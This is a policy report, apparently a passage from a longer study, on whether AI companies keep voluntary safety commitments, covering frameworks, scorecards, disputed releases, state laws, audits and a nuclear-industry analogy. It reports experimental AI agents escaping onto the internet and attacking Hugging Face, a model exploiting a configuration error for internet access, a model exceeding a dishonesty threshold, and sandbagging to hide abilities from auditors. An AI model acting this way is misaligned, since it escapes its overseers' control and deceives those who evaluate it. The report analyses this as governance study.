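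The programmes were hypothetical, and respondents were told to assume that companies would keep their commitments. In actual politics, NGOs would dispute the companies' claims, and a scandal could revive support for a law. The experiments also measured opinions within one survey, not whether legislators later passed fewer laws. They make it plausible that self-regulation delays or prevents legislation, but they don't show how often it does.

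Voluntary rules have sometimes supported binding law. OECD guidance on minerals gave companies a way to comply with Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, and the UN's principles on human rights became a model for due diligence laws. Vogel also notes that some private rules have strengthened governments' control over business.

Companies that already pay for good conduct may ask for a law that requires it of their competitors. Mayer and Gereffi argue that Nike and Gap have a reason to support regulation that binds unbranded rivals. When Bangladesh adopted stronger labour rules for its clothing industry and a much higher minimum wage in 2010, many of the largest buyers, including Walmart, H&M and Gap, supported the changes.

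The share of companies that join may help explain whether a private standard makes a law more or less likely. If half an industry pays to meet a strict standard, those companies have reason to want a law that binds their competitors, and the public still sees a problem. If every company signs a modest standard, both the companies and the public have less reason to want a law. No study here tests this directly, but the reasoning suggests that complete membership, which regimes usually treat as a success, can make a weak standard harder to replace.

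## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety commitments?

Leading AI companies have mostly kept their promises to publish safety rules. They have been less reliable about following those rules, or leaving them unchanged, when doing so would have delayed a release or slowed training. Outsiders struggle to assess this more precisely because they can read a company's documents but rarely see how it makes decisions.

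### What a safety framework contains

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve companies describe safeguards for releasing a model, how they will be held accountable, and how they will update their frameworks. Nine set danger thresholds, nine say when they would halt a release, and eight say when they would halt development.

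Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three dangers, each with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High for biology, for example, if it could give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI tests its models for such abilities and promises not to release one that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model reaches Critical if it could, for instance, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. The framework then also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model.

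Insiders make the main decisions. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. Anthropic's board can change the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. The policy's change log lists five versions between February and July 2026.

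| Company | Framework | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers didn't intend), automated research |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI |
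| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, loss of control |

The Anthropic row is based on the July 2026 version of its framework, and the other rows are based on METR's December 2025 comparison. Meta has since published a fuller framework that also covers loss of control, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its own.

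### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, report what the models could and couldn't do, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024, but xAI never did. The White House created no way to check whether the companies complied.

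Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty have done so. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, are among the signatories that still had no framework in mid-2026. xAI published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a more complete version six months after its deadline. Failure to publish a framework is the clearest breach of the Seoul commitments, because anyone can identify it without interpreting a threshold.

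### What the scorecards measured

The White House commitments were often vague, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got the point for an indicator only if it had published evidence itself by the end of 2024. The sixteen signatories scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero there.

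A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights. Except on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did, and some may have had good reasons to keep quiet about security. Several of the companies mostly don't develop models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, but this may be a selection effect, since companies that already took safety seriously had more reason to join. Wang and colleagues also could not know what the companies would have done without the commitments.

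*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the text of the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Phrases like "may consider" received lower marks than firm promises. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

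A company that matched the best score among its peers on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median. The typical company could therefore score much higher by matching its peers, although a standard taken from nuclear power may seem unfair to AI companies, which have had only a few years to develop these practices. SaferAI, the group behind the study, has a possible conflict of interest because it helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%.

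For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. The evidence included test results, research papers and a survey that five of the companies answered. The overall grade is a poor measure of whether companies kept their promises, because it also covers matters such as military work and whether a company endorsed a statement on superintelligence. The grade for safety frameworks is more relevant.

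| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

Anthropic's 34% is for an older version of its policy, from before the changes of February 2026.

None of these studies could observe a company deciding whether to release a model, so a company could score well for a detailed document it ignored, or badly for a short one despite good practices. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its tests), although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

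### Three disputed releases

Cases where keeping a promise would have delayed a product are more revealing. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has collected several. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes them and the companies' replies.

In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. In its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards but acknowledged that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied to the Midas Project that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It said it had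 no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

If they are right, OpenAI broke its own rule. If OpenAI is right, the safeguards depended on an ability the company couldn't reliably measure, so the rule gave much less protection than it seemed to. No independent body could decide who was right before the release.

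Google's case depended on what counts as a new model. In its framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a new version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If so, Google may have done the tests it promised, but its first answer was misleading and the public couldn't see the results when Deep Think was released.

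xAI came closest to a plain breach because its rule contained a number. Its August 2025 framework ruled out releasing a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test of honesty called MASK. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. That is a weak defence, since a coding model may act on a user's computer with little supervision, and dishonesty could do more harm there than in a chat. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just within the limit.

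Gallagher's examples come from a group that looks for violations, so they can't show how often companies break their promises. But they suggest that a company under pressure to release a model will interpret its own rules in its favor.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy required it to put stricter safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain level of capability. The third version, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

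Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it found the thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might not be able to meet the strictest requirements alone. According to a report Anthropic cited by the research organisation RAND, security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

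The new policy adds the argument that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe. It acknowledges that this had not yet happened.

This was a revision rather than a breach. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and was writing in a personal capacity, also says the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. His account is still strong evidence that a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether its model has crossed a threshold when crossing it would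 burden the company.

Some commitments to slow down remain, but they depend on how close competitors are. If Anthropic develops a model that can largely automate AI research, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it has committed to delaying development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

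In exchange, the policy commits Anthropic to providing more information. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, though this review doesn't assess outcomes. An outside expert has to review a risk report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

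*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the extra transparency but notes that most of it is still self-reported. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than retaining promises the company won't follow, but cautions that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally.

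The old policy did change Anthropic's behaviour, by the company's own account. To meet the requirements for models that might help people make biological weapons, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It put these and other safeguards into effect for the relevant models in May 2025. Anthropic might have built something similar anyway, but the policy made the safeguards a condition of release, and such a deadline often matters inside a company. The policy therefore worked where, according to Anthropic, the cost of compliance was reasonable, and Anthropic rewrote it before reaching the levels where compliance might have been very expensive.

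### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some training in 2026 even though it had earlier weakened its pledge to pause. In July, AI agents running on its experimental models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI also decided that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

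OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It later confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the resulting controls on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), models now have to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release. OpenAI trains research models without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also said it had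 held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

This is the best evidence that a company will accept delays for safety. The framework's contribution is harder to determine. The Critical threshold gave OpenAI a reason to tighten its rules for Astra, and on 7 August the company began requiring monitoring whenever that model used tools. But the first pause also followed a real attack on another company, which might have led OpenAI to stop some work even without a framework. Nearly all the details come from OpenAI.

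The pauses are also relevant to Anthropic's argument about competition. OpenAI stopped some of its work while Anthropic, its main rival, did not. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic said that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary and pointed to a 186-page risk report. This shows that a leading developer can pause some of its work alone for a few weeks, but not that it could do so for a year.

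The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control while it removed safeguards from them. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

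OpenAI has since announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It could produce the evidence about conduct that the scorecards lack, as long as the assessors can publish unwelcome findings. But OpenAI set up the pilot itself and could presumably end it.

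### How the frameworks became law

Lawmakers largely built on the documents that companies were already publishing, as happened with other voluntary standards that became law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The company chooses most of the content but can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is also small relative to revenue. Gallagher reports that Anthropic was approaching revenue of $20 billion a year, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes.

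New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires companies to publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, reports that both states considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the requirement. Illinois included it in S.B. 315, approved in 2026.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. The code is more specific than SB 53, including in its requirement that frameworks set measurable risk levels, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. This makes it harder for a company to define danger so vaguely that nobody can tell when a model has become dangerous.

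These laws should discourage some of the conduct in the disputed cases, because a company that interprets its own rules generously could now be fined. They do much less to prevent weak rules, since SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### One policy to revise, another to obey

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a separate document for legal compliance. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI (2026) introduced a Frontier Governance Framework in May, saying its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that go beyond the law.

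Gallagher objects that Anthropic's compliance document commits the company to much less than its voluntary policy does, since the document defines risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic obeyed that document would probably find that it had. On this view, the law holds Anthropic only to the weaker document, and the company can still rewrite its stronger voluntary policy.

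Companies also have ordinary reasons to keep two documents. Anthropic says it wants its main policy to focus on the worst risks, and that laws such as SB 53 define catastrophic risk differently. A company that faced a fine for every missed goal would probably publish less ambitious goals. Separate documents may therefore encourage more ambitious voluntary policies, but those policies may not be legally binding.

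The compliance documents may also leave out some of the riskiest work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models, and to internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The Hugging Face attack came from experimental models in a research environment, so it isn't obvious that such a document would cover it. California brought its case under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply regardless of what a company put in its framework and let the state challenge other public statements about safety.

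### Federal law in December 2026

The United States still has no federal law requiring safety frameworks. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers burdensome. It softened its position a little after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, officials considered a formal government review of the most capable models before release, but the order they issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access.

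Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes the three main proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. None had become law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so the developer would no longer have the final say on whether its safeguards were good enough.

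## Where do these precedents fit frontier AI, and where do they fail?

A frontier AI developer writes its own safety rules, interprets them, and decides what to do after a breach. In the older regimes, someone else usually did at least one of these jobs, so private rules for AI look less promising in this respect. In other respects, AI should be easier to govern than timber or clothing, mainly because so few companies build the most capable models.

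### Standards, labels and buyers

Rules that companies write for themselves can get weaker without anyone breaking them. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. If a company promises only that its model won't add to the danger rival models already pose, one careless release by a rival lets it relax its own safeguards, and other companies can then do the same.

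Companies can fairly answer that nobody knows enough yet to write detailed rules from outside, and that they learn from each other. Once one developer adopts a practice, its rivals can't easily call it impractical. The companies' argument was strong in 2023 but is weaker now that the EU's code of practice sets criteria for frameworks.

AI also has no common safety label, and safer models don't sell for more, which makes private rules less likely to work. But price premiums hardly mattered in other industries, because pressure from large buyers was usually enough to make suppliers join. Governments, hospitals and banks could put similar pressure on AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends audit requirements in public procurement, with the strictest for health and defence.

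A label for some AI products has started to appear. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service that combines a standard audit of a firm's controls with a certificate for AI agents, which testers recheck every quarter. The service may help a business choose an agent, but it isn't designed to show how a developer trains its models or decides to release them.

### A handful of companies

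Private rules are more likely to work when there are few companies to watch. Factory auditors had thousands of sites to cover, whereas an auditor of frontier AI could keep a team inside every leading developer all year.

Another reason for optimism is that AI developers depend on expert staff who understand the risks and can easily find another job. They therefore have much more to fear from their workers' opinion of their safety record than a logging company does. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment. Most of the laws and proposals that CSIS compared also protect employees who report dangers.

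The companies also share a reputation. After OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had hacked other companies, a September 2026 poll found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). If one developer's accident leads to strict laws for all, each has a reason to want the others to be careful.

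Because frontier AI has few developers, it is easier to find out what companies do than in timber. But having few clients makes an auditor more dependent on each of them. Rating agencies gave in to pressure mainly when a few banks arranged most mortgage securities. Brundage and colleagues likewise take Enron's failure to show the danger of auditors earning most of their money from a few large clients. The small number of developers is therefore an advantage mainly if they don't choose and pay their own auditors.

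### Measuring a catastrophe that hasn't happened

Researchers could test forest certification because satellites record forest loss every year. Safety frameworks address rare, extreme harms, so a similar study of them is impossible. This makes private rules less likely to work, because nobody can tell a good regime from a useless one by its results.

Suppose developers would cause a catastrophe in 2% of years with no rules, and a private regime halves that to 1%. The chance of a decade with no catastrophe is then about 82% without the regime and 90% with it, so such a decade would be almost no evidence that the regime worked.

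Near misses are more common and could partly fill the gap. For example, developers could count how often a model gains unauthorised access to another system, and an outside body could check the count. But a fall in small incidents doesn't guarantee a fall in the largest risks, and a company that monitors its models less will also find fewer incidents. Stelling and colleagues point out that older high-risk industries improved gradually by learning from accidents. AI developers won't have that chance if the first serious accident is irreversible.

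### Fast change, secrecy and tests that models can detect

The FSC can certify a forest for five years because forests change slowly. An audit of an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues, which makes private rules less likely to work. They propose examining the whole company as well as its models, since things like who can halt a release change more slowly. Auditors would reassess the company after a major release or a serious incident, and findings would expire once their assumptions no longer held. This would help, but audits of a developer's procedures would also need to include new tests of its models, or they could achieve as little as the later audits of Responsible Care.

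Secrecy is another obstacle, because an auditor needs to see things that criminals or rivals would like to steal, such as model weights and security plans. The problem is solvable, since financial auditors and penetration testers (hackers a company pays to find its weaknesses) already handle secrets of this kind. An auditor could, for instance, read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises. But Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users.

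Models may also conceal dangerous abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. At Yue Yuen, managers coached workers on what to tell inspectors. With AI, the model itself could deceive inspectors, perhaps without the developer knowing, which is a strong reason not to rely on tests alone. Auditors do have some tools that factory inspectors lacked. They could study a model's internal workings and compare its behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use, much as engineers in Gujarat returned unannounced to repeat pollution readings. But these checks need deep access, and researchers are still developing them.

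### Governments that want the technology

A government that wants AI for its military and intelligence services may not want safety rules to delay its use. In May 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

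The same interest can make a government want to inspect models. CSIS reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to test models from five developers before release, and that in June 2026 the government blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models. Security interests give the state more power over AI than it had over forest labels, but it may use that power for purposes other than safety. The order on Anthropic's models, for example, restricted who could use them but didn't require them to be safer.

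Political pressure could also make companies abandon their promises, as it probably did with the American banks that left the Equator Principles. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes Anthropic's chief executive, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, as a "MAGA bogeyman". A developer that depends on government contracts may drop an unpopular promise rather than defend it.

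### The problem of one defector

If one logging company leaves the FSC, the remaining certified forests still benefit. With AI, a single reckless developer might cause the catastrophe that all the others had avoided. Anthropic used a similar argument when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

How much one defector matters depends on the harm. If OpenAI contains its agents better, they are less likely to attack another company, whatever Meta does. But if OpenAI refuses to help someone make a biological weapon, that person may turn to another company's model. The risk of a defector is therefore a serious objection to voluntary limits on some kinds of misuse, but a weaker objection to each company's safeguards against accidents.

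ICANN can deal with defectors because a company can't sell .com names without its permission. Control over advanced chips and cloud computing might give similar power over AI developers. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could refuse to supply developers that break a safety agreement, and cloud companies could stop providing them with computing power.

This would be harder than removing a name from the internet. Chips that Nvidia has already sold keep working, and some developers own large data centres. Nvidia also makes money from each sale, while Google sells cloud computing and competes with the developers it would have to police. ICANN got control of its chokepoint with a government's help, and private regulation of AI would probably need that too. California's legislature passed a modest version in S.B. 1047, which would have made operators of large computing clusters check their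 customers, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The later state bills in CSIS's comparison put no such duty on operators.

Developers could also make their promises enforceable by contract, as brands did in the Bangladesh Accord. Under a binding agreement, an outside party could have taken the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards to arbitrators. That party would be harder to choose, because nobody represents all the possible victims of an AI catastrophe the way unions represent garment workers. Arbitrators would also need the power to stop a release quickly, since a payment afterwards might be of little use.

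### How nuclear operators check each other

The nuclear industry resembles frontier AI more closely than any of the six main precedents does. It has relatively few operators, expert staff and sensitive information, and its worst accidents are rare but severe.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that the heads of American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year, before the presidential commission on the accident published its final report. They expected that another accident would endanger every nuclear company, including the careful ones.

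Camacho (2026) explains in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that INPO monitors operating data continuously and visits plants periodically. Its teams, which include specialists from other companies' plants, report their findings confidentially to the plant's management. INPO then shares useful practices with other members. Every American company with a nuclear plant belongs. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, calls INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

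After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators created an international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which also organises peer reviews and shares lessons from incidents.

The absence of US nuclear accidents since INPO began, which Camacho notes, is weak evidence of its effect, as the example of the quiet decade shows. Better evidence comes from a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, which modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every company joined INPO, so there were no similar non-members for comparison, and the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Devanney, who thinks INPO regulates plants far better than the NRC does, says the worst plants moved closer to the best, but attributes much of the rise in output during the 1980s to growing demand for electricity. INPO probably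 made plants more reliable, but it is harder to say how much it reduced the risk of a meltdown.

WANO's record includes a clear failure. The company that ran Japan's Fukushima plant was a member when a tsunami caused three meltdowns there in 2011. At the time, WANO's reviewers concentrated on how staff operated a plant and paid less attention to its design, a gap much like the one in the audits at Rana Plaza.

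INPO also relies on institutions that can punish its members. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its managers had not changed enough. After the shutdown, INPO's president wrote a harsh letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Insurers add financial pressure by referring to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

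After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered a private safety body for offshore drilling, modelled on the nuclear industry's. Its co-chairman said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, as Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported. But a successful private regime can weaken the regulator it depends on. The NRC's chair has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer inspections.

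| | American nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Mostly regional monopolies when INPO began | Intense competition for customers and staff |
| Does safety save money? | Often: recovering from a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million | Sometimes, but monitoring uses computing power and delays cost sales |
| Regulator that can stop operations | The NRC | No federal one in the United States |
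| Role of insurers | They use INPO's practices to set terms | Just beginning |
| Companies outside the regime | Several reactor startups | Many, including Chinese developers |

Nuclear startups show how hard it is to extend a club to companies with a different culture. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit fully.

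In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried peer review on a small scale by assessing the safety of each other's systems. A permanent version could spread good practices quickly, but rivals might find it hard to show each other their unreleased models. They would also have no equivalent of the NRC to turn to when a member ignored the findings.

### Audits under the White House accord

The most prominent attempt to bring outside auditors into AI companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord has no legal force, though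 Trump called it morally binding.

The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. There is no deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

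Desai points out that the accord also leaves open who may audit and what independence means. One developer could hire a demanding evaluator while another hired the firm that had designed its controls, and both would keep the promise. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is sound. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), also written by an auditor, warns that firms that do the work properly could be undercut by those that don't, a weakness that mortgage ratings also had.

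### Legal duties and licensed verifiers

Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have expertise in AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents.

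According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the developer can remove trade secrets and security details from the report before sending it to the state and publishing it. The law gives officials no explicit right to see the full version. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat.

Mandatory audits improve on voluntary ones because a company can't cancel them. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a company with vague rules could pass easily.

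A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, addresses part of this problem. According to DLA Piper, the government would license and supervise private verifiers, and developers would hire them. Virginia has told officials to study the idea. A verifier that approved bad practices could presumably lose its licence. Licensing could exclude incompetent verifiers, but it wouldn't stop a developer from looking for the most lenient licensed one.

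According to CSIS, developers that sign the EU's code of practice must have third-party evaluators test a model unless it is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable experts. The second exception is understandable while there are few experts, but it gives companies less reason to look hard for them.

The industry may also create its own standards body. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. The financial authority is private, but federal law requires most American securities brokers to join it, and the SEC supervises it. An AI body without that legal backing would be closer to Responsible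 Care.

### What auditors can see, and who could pay them

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, divides AI audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first audits to reach even the lowest level. Since then, OpenAI has announced its pilot with four organisations working inside the company. Several contributors to the paper work for groups that assess AI, so they have an interest in demand for audits, but the paper is frank about how limited current audits are.

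Government testing avoids the problem of payment, though it isn't very open. The order Trump signed in June asks developers to give the government a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In September, advocacy groups complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the government hadn't published the framework for these reviews.

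Insurers could give developers a financial reason to accept good audits by charging less to cover well-audited models. Because insurers pay for accidents, they also have a reason to prefer strict auditors. But they have no long record of AI losses to base premiums on, and the worst catastrophe could cost more than they could pay. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks, and call on governments to decide quickly whether to allow this. Insurance therefore looks more useful for common accidents than for the extreme harms that safety frameworks address.

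The Gujarat experiment suggests that it would be better to pay auditors from a common fund and assign them at random. With six companies, this would be cheap compared with what they spend on training, though it might be hard to find enough qualified auditors with no ties to any of them. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on developers, but under both the accord and the Illinois law, developers still hire their own auditors.
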